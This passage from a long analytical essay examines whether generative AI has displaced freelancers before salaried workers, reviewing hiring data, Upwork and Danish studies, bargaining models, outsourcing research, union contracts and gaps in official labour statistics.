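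The exposed occupations also followed an unusual path during the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, but the decline continued to about 17 points below the old level. If firms had simply been correcting earlier over-hiring, one would expect the decline to have stopped at the old level.

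Rising interest rates are another possible cause of the hiring decline. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes the decline's timing as somewhat surprising, because AI models could do so little in 2022. The US central bank began raising rates sharply in March of that year, and SIEPR cites two papers that link the start of the decline to those increases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference. But they concede that their measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

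The researchers found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which suggests that a general hiring slowdown may not fully explain the results. A slowdown could look like an AI effect because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people start them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hit that age group hardest.

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in a large government survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey.

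The more of the early decline in salaried hiring we attribute to AI, the weaker the case that AI hit freelancers first. If AI caused the decline from the start, salaried hiring fell at almost the same time as freelance work. If interest rates caused the early part, AI reached salaried hiring later than it reached the freelance platforms.

Payroll records also include the staff of outsourcing companies, so some of the jobs that young workers didn't get may have been at those companies, doing work for clients.

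Older kinds of AI had already affected salaried work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the claim that freelancers were affected first can apply only to generative AI.

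### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by two US research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

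A small drop in hiring could have caused the whole shortfall. If white-collar employment was on its old trend in April 2023 and a fifth of staff leave each year, hiring about 8% below normal for three and a half years would be enough. A company that usually hires 25 people a year would have hired 23 each year.

But the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, thinks it was always going to end. She told Fortune that personal computers and the internet created a boom in office jobs, and that AI is not the main reason it is over (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work*). Professional and business services grew from 14.9% of private employment in 2000 to a record 17.6% in 2022, then began to shrink.

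Within that sector, the share of administrative and support jobs fell from 47.5% in 2020 to 39.5% in 2025. If these figures follow the usual US industry categories, the group includes temp agencies and call-centre companies. In that case, some outsourced work would have been losing share for reasons that had little to do with generative AI, since part of the period came before ChatGPT.

The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their most specific evidence of an AI effect concerns junior jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

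### Did firms that adopted AI hire fewer people?

The ADP records don't show which firms use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared AI users with non-users in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including journalism, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

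Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had seen no change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who didn't. Hours of employment also hadn't changed at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, relative to other workplaces. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in both comparisons.

Humlum and Vestergaard point out that hiring and firing cost little in Denmark, as in the United States. This makes Denmark a useful place to test premise 2, because expensive dismissals are unlikely to explain why employment held up there. Employees may instead have found other things to do. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. Some of those tasks might otherwise have gone to freelancers, but the Danish records don't show what firms bought from outside.

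Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, but mostly not because of the firms that had adopted chatbots. Young workers' share of employment across the 11 occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could account for at most 0.14 points of this drop.

The study may still miss some effects of AI. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work, so the comparison group included AI users. Firms may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If firms that used AI and firms that didn't both did this, comparing them would show no difference. The data also end in December 2024, when AI agents were still weak.

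Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who used American résumés and job postings and found that junior employment declined at firms that adopted AI. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertises for people with generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures ordinary use of chatbots, since a company can give everyone ChatGPT without advertising for an AI specialist. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger may therefore be measuring firms that build AI into their operations, while Humlum and Vestergaard may be measuring firms whose staff use chatbots.

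A third figure that often comes up in this debate seems to be a mistake. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues state in their review that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%. The number matches one in an early version of the ADP study, but that study measured employment rather than hiring, and its data didn't show which firms had adopted AI.

Payment records suggest that employment grew at firms that spent heavily on AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's data on AI spending to workforce records for 21,559 US firms. After heavy spenders adopted AI, their headcount rose by about 10% and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little saw no significant change.

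AI probably didn't cause all of that growth. According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, the heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months. That is about $1,700 a month for a firm with 50 employees, where growth of 10% means five more people. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI and hire five people because it can now afford both. According to HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, the workforce records come from public professional profiles. People may update these sooner after getting a job than after losing one.

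These headcount figures and Stevens's study of platform spending come closest to comparing outsourced and salaried work among similar firms. The platforms' share of spending fell while heavy AI users added staff, which seems to support the claim. But that share also falls when a firm simply grows, so if heavy AI users were the fastest-growing firms, their growth could explain part of both results.

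Executives mostly say that AI has not led to job losses so far. Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% had reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These are shares of employers, not jobs, so total entry-level hiring could still have fallen if the employers that reduced it were much larger than those that increased it.

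Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that US executives saw little effect on employment up to about the end of 2025, but expected AI to reduce headcount by 1.2% over the following three years. Firms could easily make a cut that small without layoffs. A firm with 1,000 employees and 20% annual turnover could do it by leaving 12 posts unfilled out of the roughly 600 that come open in that time.

### Freelancers and employees in the same occupation

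There seems to be very little research that follows both freelancers and employees within one occupation after ChatGPT's release.

Some of the evidence is about workers' worries rather than changes in their work. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), freelancers were generally more concerned than employees that AI would replace them, because their income was less stable. But every programmer in the sample was an employee, while the writers, designers and artists included both freelancers and employees, so some of the difference in concern may be due to occupation.

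Labour force surveys offer larger samples. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, summarises a study of 31 European countries that tracks people's moves between employment and self-employment and relates them to the technology used in their occupations. The same method could show whether self-employed translators have been leaving the occupation faster than salaried ones. But a translator who loses half her clients is still self-employed, so a survey that records only her status would not show the loss.

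Counting freelancers can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a translation agency dismisses ten employees and they all start freelancing. If there is no more freelance work than before, the existing freelancers have to share it with ten new competitors. But the count would show ten more freelancers and ten fewer employees, as though AI had hurt only employees.

Tax records would be better because they show how much people earn. A researcher could take everyone who worked as a translator in 2021, divide them into freelancers and employees, and follow their incomes whatever they did next. That would stop people who later switched between freelance and salaried work from distorting the result. It would also show whether those who lost translation work found something else.

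Even within the same occupation, salaried workers and freelancers don't do identical work. Salaried translators may work on court judgments or safety documents, while freelancers translate more of the product descriptions. Illustrators are probably harder to compare, because so many of them freelance that there may be too few employees. Those with salaried jobs, for example at a games studio, may also spend much of the week in meetings with designers and programmers.

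### What a decisive test would look like

A convincing test needs one firm that uses both salaried workers and freelancers for the same task. Suppose the coffee-machine company has 100 similar manuals to translate each year. It randomly assigns 50 to its own translators and 50 to freelancers, so that neither group gets the easier texts. It then gives each group's managers the same AI model and the same freedom to use it, and records who or what translates each manual from then on.

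If AI takes over the freelancers' manuals six months before the employees' manuals, freelance work is affected earlier. If it eventually takes over 30 of the freelancers' manuals but only 10 of the employees', freelance work is affected more. If it takes over both sets at the same rate, who writes a manual makes no difference to whether the company automates it.

Freelancers could still lose far more work than employees in that last case. Suppose each group starts with 50 manuals and the AI takes over ten from each. The employees now work faster, so they also do 20 that used to go to freelancers. That leaves the freelancers with 20 manuals and the employees with 60. AI has automated a fifth of each group's work, but the freelancers have lost 60% of theirs. The company therefore has to record where each manual goes, because it couldn't tell from its payments to freelancers whether an AI model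 or an employee had replaced them.

The company could also test the premises separately. For premise 1, it could give half of the employees' manuals the same written brief that freelancers receive. If managers then automated those manuals as readily as the freelancers' manuals, the brief would explain the difference. Testing premise 2 would require companies in several countries, because the gap should be larger in Italy, where dismissing people is expensive, than in Denmark. One company's translation department would be too small, and the test would have to run long enough to include some resignations, since automating a vacant job involves no firing cost.

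Existing data could provide a rougher version sooner. Ramp has records of what firms pay freelance platforms, and its partner Revelio has records of whom they employ. Researchers could check whether firms that cut their platform spending also hired fewer writers and designers than similar firms did. They would need to measure spending in dollars rather than as a share of the total, and compare it with new hires rather than headcount. The payments don't show what each freelancer did, so the firms would also have to supply their invoices.

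## Bargaining power of freelancers, outsourced workers and employees

Workers can keep their work but on worse terms, which counts of jobs and staff don't show. A client that still hires its usual translator may pay her less because it could now use AI instead. How much less depends on each side's *outside option*, the best alternative it has if they don't agree.

### A simple bargaining formula

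Let *r* be the least a worker would accept for a job, *m* the most the client would pay given its alternatives, and *b* the worker's share of the gap between them. The price is

*r* + *b*(*m* − *r*).

Suppose a translator would translate one of the coffee-machine company's manuals for $200, because she could earn that elsewhere in the same time. The company would pay up to $500, which is what an agency charges. If they split the gap equally, *b* is 0.5 and the price is $350. If AI can then produce an equally good translation for $250, including the cost of checking it, the company won't pay her more than $250, and the price falls to $225. If her other clients also switch to AI and she becomes willing to work for $150, the price falls to $200.

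The company doesn't have to use the AI for this to happen. But if the AI cost only $100, no price would suit both sides, and she would lose the job.

Other freelancers are alternatives too. If an equally good translator would do the manual for $210, then *m* is $210, the price is $205, and an AI that costs $250 doesn't affect the price. AI should therefore lower prices first for freelancers who used to be hard to replace, and affect the others once it is cheap enough to undercut them.

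### Does experience still count on Upwork?

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tests whether clients have started to treat freelancers as interchangeable. It covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers who each started at least one contract in 2022 and together completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

The researchers divided what clients can see about a freelancer into self-presentation (her title, description and skill tags), credentials (her education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (her ratings, badges and feedback from earlier clients) and hourly rate. They used a language model to turn the text in each of the first three parts into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so they did not have to decide in advance which degrees or skills matter.

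For each quarter, they then used these numbers to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get. They made the prediction with all 16 combinations of the four parts and averaged how much each part raised or lowered it. This average is called a Shapley value. Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare how these values changed in more and less exposed kinds of work.

After ChatGPT's release, contracts for translation, the most exposed work, fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work such as audio production. The combined contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation to the prediction fell by 7.8%, with each accounting for about a third of the drop, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the combined contribution was down 10.1% and the contribution of price was up 1.8%.

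UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* interprets the 7.8% as a drop in how well skills and experience predict who gets hired. But the same number could appear if clients hired fewer translators and chose among them as before. The prediction doesn't include a freelancer's job category, but her title, degree and past contracts all show that she is a translator, and her hourly rate mostly doesn't. A fall in demand for translators would therefore lower those three values. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four values together have to fall by about as much as demand does. They consider the rise in the value of price the important result, but it could also have another cause. If clients across Upwork moved towards cheaper freelancers, and translators charge less than average, the value of price would rise for translators without AI being involved.

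Two further tests address the question more directly. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles got more work than those with weak ones. Afterwards, this gap narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the final year. Contracts also shifted towards freelancers who charged below-median rates. The shift was small and uncertain over the whole period but reached 7.9% in the final year.

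The first result is weaker than it looks, because freelancers with strong profiles had more work to lose, as did the top earners in Hui and colleagues' study. If strong profiles averaged 1.0 and weak ones 0.3 on the logarithmic scale Siddiq and Zhang use, and a tenth of each group stopped getting any work, the averages would fall to 0.90 and 0.27. The gap would narrow by 0.07, which is close to the researchers' estimate of 0.064.

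The shift to cheaper freelancers is better evidence, because expensive and cheap freelancers started with more similar amounts of work, but it might still be chance. The researchers shuffled the exposure scores among 102 job categories 2,000 times. About 12% of the shuffles matched or exceeded the final year's effect on price, and only 0.5% also matched or exceeded the narrowing of the gap between strong and weak profiles.

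Siddiq and Zhang list other limits. They saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, and their data left out people who had closed their accounts. They had no data on proposals or on the order in which Upwork listed freelancers. They also could not tell whether individual clients had changed their minds or different clients were now hiring.

The exposure scores also rate logo and graphic design at zero, although image generators reduced demand for design work. The comparison group therefore includes many freelancers whom AI had already affected, which probably makes the estimates too small.

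The study measures who gets hired, not what they are paid. In the hourly contracts Siddiq and Zhang could check, a freelancer's own rate varied by about $8 over time, while rates differed by about $46 between freelancers. Experienced freelancers seem to have lost contracts to cheaper rivals more than they cut their rates.

### Freelancers who use the tools that replace them

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Israt Jahan (a pseudonym), a marketer, said that clients who offer her less explain, "I can do this with AI, too." The client may be wrong, but if she can't tell, or can't afford to lose the job, the claim lowers her price as effectively as an AI that could do the work.

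Another freelancer said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now did it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how AI can push prices down but not how often it does.

Of the 30 freelancers, 21 said they used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both. Eleven of the 16 thought it mainly threatened someone else, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or freelancers in another field. Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to stay competitive, but when competitors and clients use it too, the market price falls.

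The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the translator's $200 minimum is for ten hours at $20 an hour. If AI cuts the work to four hours, her minimum falls to $80.

| Who uses AI | Least she would accept | Most the client would pay | Price | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $200 | $500 | $350 | $35 |
| Only she does | $80 | $500 | $290 | $72.50 |
| Everyone does, and a rival would charge $120 | $80 | $120 | $100 | $25 |
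| Only her rivals do | $200 | $120 | No deal | – |

Using AI is her best choice whatever the others do, but she earns less per hour when everyone uses it than she did when nobody used it. She also needs orders for two and a half times as many manuals to fill the same working week.

Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, estimates that freelancers could partly offset lower pay for paid tasks by using AI to spend less time on unpaid ones. But the freelancers Latif surveyed and interviewed in Nairobi also reported stronger competition, and their competitors can use AI to save time too.

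### From writing drafts to correcting them

AI may also weaken freelancers' position by changing which skills they practise. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients increasingly produce a first draft with AI, then hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. The freelancer spends her hours removing errors instead of writing, so her writing skills fade or never develop. When AI later needs less correction, she loses that work too and has no stronger skill to offer.

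Translation went through the first part of this process before ChatGPT. Machine translation turned many translators into "post-editors", who correct the software's output for less than the normal rate. The lower rate can be unfair, because finding a mistake in fluent text sometimes takes more care than translating it from scratch. Most platform freelancers have no professional association to publish guidance on rates, as translators do, and no colleagues to review their work or employer to pay for training, as staff programmers do.

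The discount should depend on how useful the uncorrected draft is. If a raw German draft is worth $300 to the coffee-machine company and a corrected one is worth $500, the company will pay at most $200 for the corrections. An unchecked safety warning may be worth nothing, since one mistake could cause a recall. In that case, having the draft doesn't reduce the maximum the company would pay, and a specialist who can find the mistake keeps most of her bargaining power.

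A web developer in Hasan's interviews similarly said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a program with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. This is bad for beginners, who used to learn on the easy 60%, but it doesn't fit the idea that correction becomes low-paid work anyone can do. Rajpal's position paper draws partly on an unfinished interview study, and the later loss of skills it describes is a prediction.

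### Automation as a threat to employees

Employees negotiate too, and a firm that can automate their work has a better alternative if negotiations fail. Leduc and Liu built this into a model of the US labour market in *Robots or Workers?* (2020) and published a revised version as *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024).

In the model, a firm with an empty post first learns the cost of automating it. If the cost is less than the expected benefit, the firm installs a robot and withdraws the post. Otherwise it looks for a worker and, if it finds one, negotiates a wage. If it finds nobody, it keeps the post open and may automate it later. The option to automate later makes an empty post more valuable, so the firm has less need to agree to a high wage.

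Suppose an employee brings in $70,000 a year and would accept $40,000. Leaving her post empty for now is worth $4,000 to the firm, because it might find someone else. The firm would therefore pay her at most $66,000, and if they split the gap between $40,000 and $66,000 equally, she earns $53,000. If the chance to automate raises the value of the empty post to $14,000, the firm would pay her at most $56,000, and her wage falls by $5,000 to $48,000 even if the firm never automates her job.

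Leduc and Liu also tried a version in which firms automate filled jobs, but it fitted American data much worse. Their preferred model resembles the route described earlier, in which AI replaces people who leave. In that model, automation may also lower the wages of the people who stay.

The effect could be large. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), also by Leduc and Liu, the share of US income going to workers fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In their model, the share would have fallen only to about 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation would account for half of the fall. Automation also raised employment in the model, because firms are more willing to create a job when they can automate it if they can't fill it. These estimates depend on the assumption that robots can fully replace workers, and they predate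 generative AI.

Actual wages offer some support. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found that American workers in occupations that are easier to automate earn less, even where firms haven't automated the work, and that experience in those occupations raises pay by less. The effect was stronger in labour markets with more union members, as the formula predicts. If the most an employer would pay falls by $10,000, a worker who gets 70% of the gap loses $7,000, while one who gets 20% loses $2,000.

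Unions may still protect workers in other ways. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that exposure to industrial robots gave employers more power over routine workers in parts of former East Germany where unions were weaker. A strong union may be unable to stop AI from becoming a cheaper alternative to workers, but it can make that alternative harder for employers to use.

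Dismissal costs also weaken the threat against current employees, though not against freelancers or job applicants.

### When freelancing stops being a fallback

An employee's bargaining power also depends on what other work she could find. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026), a column by Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times, describes gig platforms as a safety net for people who have lost or can't find a formal job. O'Connor cites a 2023 World Bank estimate that between 154 million and 435 million people worldwide do gig work online. The bank's researchers found that this work helps people absorb a loss of income and can replace unemployment insurance.

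That net is weakening. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork reported that clients' faster adoption of AI had reduced contracts of $500 or less, which are probably the easiest for a newcomer to win. Fiverr reported a clear slowdown in demand in the second quarter, and its chief executive partly blamed better language models.

Upwork freelancers also have to pay to bid for projects. If a bid costs $2 and one in 30 succeeds, each job costs the freelancer $60 in bids. She has already spent this money by the time she negotiates, so it doesn't help her get a higher price.

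A weaker freelance market probably has little effect on most employees' wages, because their best alternative is a job with another employer. It matters more to staff translators and illustrators, because much of the work in those occupations is freelance. Employees who would never freelance can also lose bargaining power if freelancers who have lost clients apply for salaried jobs, because firms can then fill posts more easily and have less reason to raise wages.

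There are new kinds of freelance work too. O'Connor cites Mercor, which pays lawyers, journalists and bankers to improve AI models, but points out that such platforms won't necessarily take the people who lost work on the old ones.

### Could employees gain?

AI could strengthen some employees' bargaining power if it harms the outside suppliers their employer would otherwise use. Suppose the coffee-machine company's staff translator checks the safety warnings and knows each machine's history. She would accept as little as $50,000 a year, and an agency would charge $65,000 to do her work. The table shows her salary if she and the company always split the gap equally.

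| Situation | Least she would accept | Most the company would pay | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $65,000 | $57,500 |
| AI can do her work for $55,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | $52,500 |
| Freelancing pays less | $44,000 | $65,000 | $54,500 |
| Both | $44,000 | $55,000 | $49,500 |
| Freelancing pays less, the agency closes and AI can't do her work | $44,000 | $80,000 | $62,000 |

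In the last case, AI has taken over the routine translation that kept the agency in business, so the company can no longer threaten to outsource her work. Its best alternative is to train a new employee, which would cost the equivalent of $80,000 a year. She gains even though her fallback has got worse.

This is possible but unusual, because AI would have to put the agency out of business while still being unable to replace her. A new supplier that combines AI with a few specialists could also restore the threat of outsourcing. The employees with the best chance are probably those who know things about the firm, such as why it once had to rename a valve, rather than only about the occupation. Arnoud's finding that experience in an automatable occupation pays less suggests that knowing how to translate is not enough.

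### What outsourcing has cost workers

There is no good estimate yet of what displacement by generative AI costs a worker over a lifetime. Earlier waves of outsourcing give some idea of how much a worker's pay depends on being employed directly by the firm.

*The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2017) followed German jobs in catering, cleaning, security and logistics that firms moved to contractors. Wages fell by about 10% to 15% relative to similar jobs that stayed in-house. The work was much the same, so the workers had mainly lost the extra pay that some firms give all their staff. Preliminary results in the US Department of Labor's *The Effects of Domestic Outsourcing of Labor Services on Job Quality* show a long-run loss of about 5% of earnings for American workers in the same kinds of jobs.

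In Italy, Daruich, Kuntze and colleagues found the largest losses in non-routine manual jobs, while workers who did abstract, cognitive tasks gained somewhat. They think some firms outsourced to get around strict employment protection. If so, what premise 2 describes has already influenced which jobs are outside the firm.

Workers who move to a contractor still have a job, so outsourcing that leads to layoffs is a closer comparison for AI. Felix and Wong (2026), in *The Displacement Effects of Domestic Outsourcing*, studied Brazilian security guards after reforms in 1993 and 1994 made outsourcing easier. Firms mostly laid off their guards and kept their other staff. Within five years, the guards were as likely to have work as they would have been otherwise, but many had changed occupation and their wages were still about 12% lower. Their lifetime losses equaled 1.2 to 1.5 years of their earlier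 pay.

The losses were concentrated among guards from high-wage firms. Freelancers don't usually receive the extra pay that such firms offer, so they have less of it to lose. An employee displaced by AI may therefore suffer a larger fall in pay than a freelancer in the same occupation, even if she is displaced later.

Brazil still needed guards after it legalized outsourcing, and Felix and Wong found in *Outsourcing, Labor Market Frictions, and Employment* that the change increased their total number, although many of the jobs went from older guards to younger newcomers. AI might leave far fewer translation jobs of any kind, though office workers may find it easier than guards did to move into a different occupation.

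Outsourcing can have some advantages for workers. Guo, Li and Wong (2026), in *Domestic Outsourcing and Employment Security*, found that Brazilian cleaners and guards employed by contractors were less likely to drop out of formal employment in their first few years, especially in cities where demand for labour fluctuated most. Presumably, a contractor that loses one client can send its guards to another. This offers less protection against AI, because many of a call-centre company's clients may want fewer agents at the same time.

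An outsourced agent's pay also depends on the price that her employer, the supplier, negotiates with its client without her. Suppose the client pays $12 an hour for her work, and the supplier needs $6 of that for its other costs and profit. The supplier can pay her at most $6. If the client threatens to switch to AI and gets the price down to $10, the supplier can pay her at most $4, even if she asks for a raise.

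### Bargaining together

Workers can improve their position by refusing to undercut each other. Take the translator who gets $205 because a rival would charge $210. If all the translators held out for $240, the company would pay it as long as AI cost $250. But if AI cost $220, the company would use it instead, and the translators would lose a job that one of them could have had for $205. Joining together removes competition from other people, but removing competition from AI requires a contract that restricts its use.

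Competition law can keep freelancers from bargaining collectively. It generally treats a self-employed person as a business, so an agreement among freelancers on minimum prices can count as price-fixing. In 2004 Ireland's competition authority objected to an agreement that set fees for freelance voice-over actors. Irish law didn't give these actors a clear right to bargain collectively until 2017. In the United States, the usual exemption from competition law for unions covers employees, although in 2022 a federal appeals court applied it to jockeys who worked as independent contractors.

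In September 2022, the European Commission issued guidelines relaxing its approach for self-employed people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. It considers them free to make collective agreements on pay and conditions if they earn at least half their income from one client, work side by side with a client's employees, or work through a digital platform that organises their labour. It also won't act against agreements with a client firm that has at least ten staff or a yearly turnover above €2 million. European translators could therefore probably bargain as a group with the coffee-machine company, but the café owner is probably too small.

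The guidelines permit an agreement but don't require the client to negotiate one. They also don't cover freelancers who fix a price among themselves with no client involved, as the Bangladeshi logo designers tried to do. No regulator intervened in that case, but the designers' rule still collapsed because newcomers could join the platform and ignore it.

American screenwriters and actors show what a union can achieve when the law is less of an obstacle. They often move from project to project like freelancers, but they usually work as employees, so their unions can bargain with all the big studios at once. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that ran until May 2026. Under it, studios couldn't require writers to use AI and had to tell them if material they gave them was AI-generated. Studios also had to pay a writer who reworked an AI draft as though she had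 written the script from scratch, not at the lower rate for a rewrite. This addressed the kind of low-paid correction work Rajpal describes, but the contract didn't oblige the studios to order as many scripts as before.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023 and won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent before making a digital replica of her, and pay for its use. Its video-game contract, which members approved in July 2025 after a strike of almost a year, has similar rules on consent and disclosure, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material from their replicas during a strike. Without that clause, a game company could keep using an actor's voice while she was on strike, and would lose much less from her refusal to work.

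Copywriters on a freelance platform would struggle to win such terms even if competition law allowed them to try. The two unions negotiated with a small group of large companies that needed their members. A platform has many more clients, and most need a freelancer only occasionally.

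## What official statistics and labour law miss

Suppose the coffee-machine company is in New York State and has 150 employees at one site. It also uses 50 freelancers to write, translate and illustrate its manuals: 20 in the United States, 15 in Germany and 15 in Kenya. Each earns about $6,000 a year from the company, which pays ten of the Americans directly and everyone else through Upwork. In January 2026 the company starts using an AI model for this work and stops giving any of it to the freelancers.

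The table shows what official sources would record, and what they would record if the company had dismissed 50 employees instead.

| Source | 50 employees dismissed | 50 freelancers no longer commissioned |
|---|---|---|
| US payroll survey | 50 fewer jobs | No change |
| US household survey | More people unemployed | Mostly shorter hours, for too few people to notice |
| US unemployment claims | Up to 50 new claims | Normally none |
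| Layoff notices | One notice, 90 days ahead | None |
| US tax forms | Lower wages for 50 people | At most ten fewer contractor forms |
| Trade data | No change | Up to $180,000 a year less in imported services |
| Business surveys on AI | The company uses AI | The company uses AI |

### Why the figures hardly move

The payroll survey counts people on employers' payrolls, so it misses freelancers. Household surveys include self-employed people, but they count anyone who did an hour's paid work in the survey week as employed, so most freelancers who lost work would still be counted as employed, with shorter hours. The monthly US household survey covers about 60,000 households, roughly one in 2,200. If 100,000 Americans translate or interpret for a living, about 45 of them would be in the sample, and only some of those would be freelancers.

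The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about freelance work in more detail in an occasional supplement to this survey. Twelve years passed between the 2005 and 2017 rounds, and six more before the July 2023 round, whose results came out in November 2024. The main estimates also cover only a person's sole or main job, so they leave out a staff translator's evening work on manuals for another firm.

American unemployment insurance normally excludes the self-employed, which is one reason Ramp calls the loss of freelance work "a blindspot for policymakers". In May 2026 California's governor ordered the state to build a dashboard of AI's effects on employment, according to *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI layoffs. The dashboard is to use unemployment insurance data, so it will generally leave out the self-employed too.

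Counting 1099 tax forms, as the reader of Ramp's newsletter suggested, looks more promising, but Congress has raised the threshold for the usual contractor form from $600 to $2,000 for payments made from 2026. A firm that pays a designer $1,500 in both 2025 and 2026 files a form only for 2025, so the number of forms will drop even if nobody loses work. Researchers can correct for this by ignoring payments under $2,000 in 2025 as well, though that removes the small jobs that AI seems most likely to replace.

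Clients also don't file this form for payments made through a platform. The platform reports those on a different form, which federal law requires only for freelancers with more than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions in a year. It doesn't require one for someone who earns $60,000 from 100 projects. Companies also don't file a contractor form for a Kenyan who works in Kenya.

European tax authorities get better information. Since 2023, the EU directive DAC7 has required platforms, including American ones, to report each EU seller's quarterly earnings, including those from personal services such as translation. By the end of January 2027, the German authorities should have the 15 German freelancers' quarterly platform income for 2026. The reports omit occupations and direct payments, and governments collect them to enforce taxes, not to study the labour market. But they show that a government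 can obtain income records from platforms.

The work of the 30 freelancers abroad counts as an import of services. Statistical offices collect data on these imports mainly from firms that make large foreign payments. Germany, for example, requires firms to report payments to or from abroad only above €50,000, up from €12,500 before 2025. The company that hired the 30 freelancers paid Upwork. Both are American, so the company's accounts show a domestic purchase.

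Business surveys record whether firms use AI, but not what they have stopped buying. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten staff, and about a fifth said they used AI in 2025. If the coffee-machine company's marketing department had been using a chatbot since 2024, the company would have given the same answer before and after it dropped the freelancers.

### Companies decide what to publish

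Researchers therefore depend on private records of Upwork's contracts, Ramp's card payments and OpenAI's conversations. Hui and colleagues could study Upwork from outside only because freelancers' work histories were public, and a platform can hide those histories at any time.

A company that publishes its own data chooses what to report. Upwork gave its 2025 findings to Axios first, presenting them as early indicators of the skills that clients will want. It also reported that it had about 80,000 AI specialists and that "AI agent" was among clients' most frequent AI-related searches. These facts may well be accurate, and they help to attract clients, but a labour ministry can't use them to find out how many translators lost work. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Upwork gave the growth in AI-related spending, but readers had to calculate the larger fall in other spending.

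The companies can also change a definition or stop publishing, whereas a statistical office normally announces its release dates in advance and keeps to them even when the figures are unfavourable.

### Could platforms provide an early warning?

Freelance work is arguably easier to observe than salaried work. Platforms record the date, price, client and description of every job. Hui's business school, WashU Olin, published an article on the Upwork findings (*Study*, 2023) in August 2023. The government published its July 2023 survey of freelancers 15 months after that article.

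The Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute launched in 2016, counts new job posts on several large platforms. A better index would add completed contracts and payments, broken down by type of work, client's country and freelancer's country. It could then show whether translators, for example, were getting fewer jobs or the same number at lower rates.

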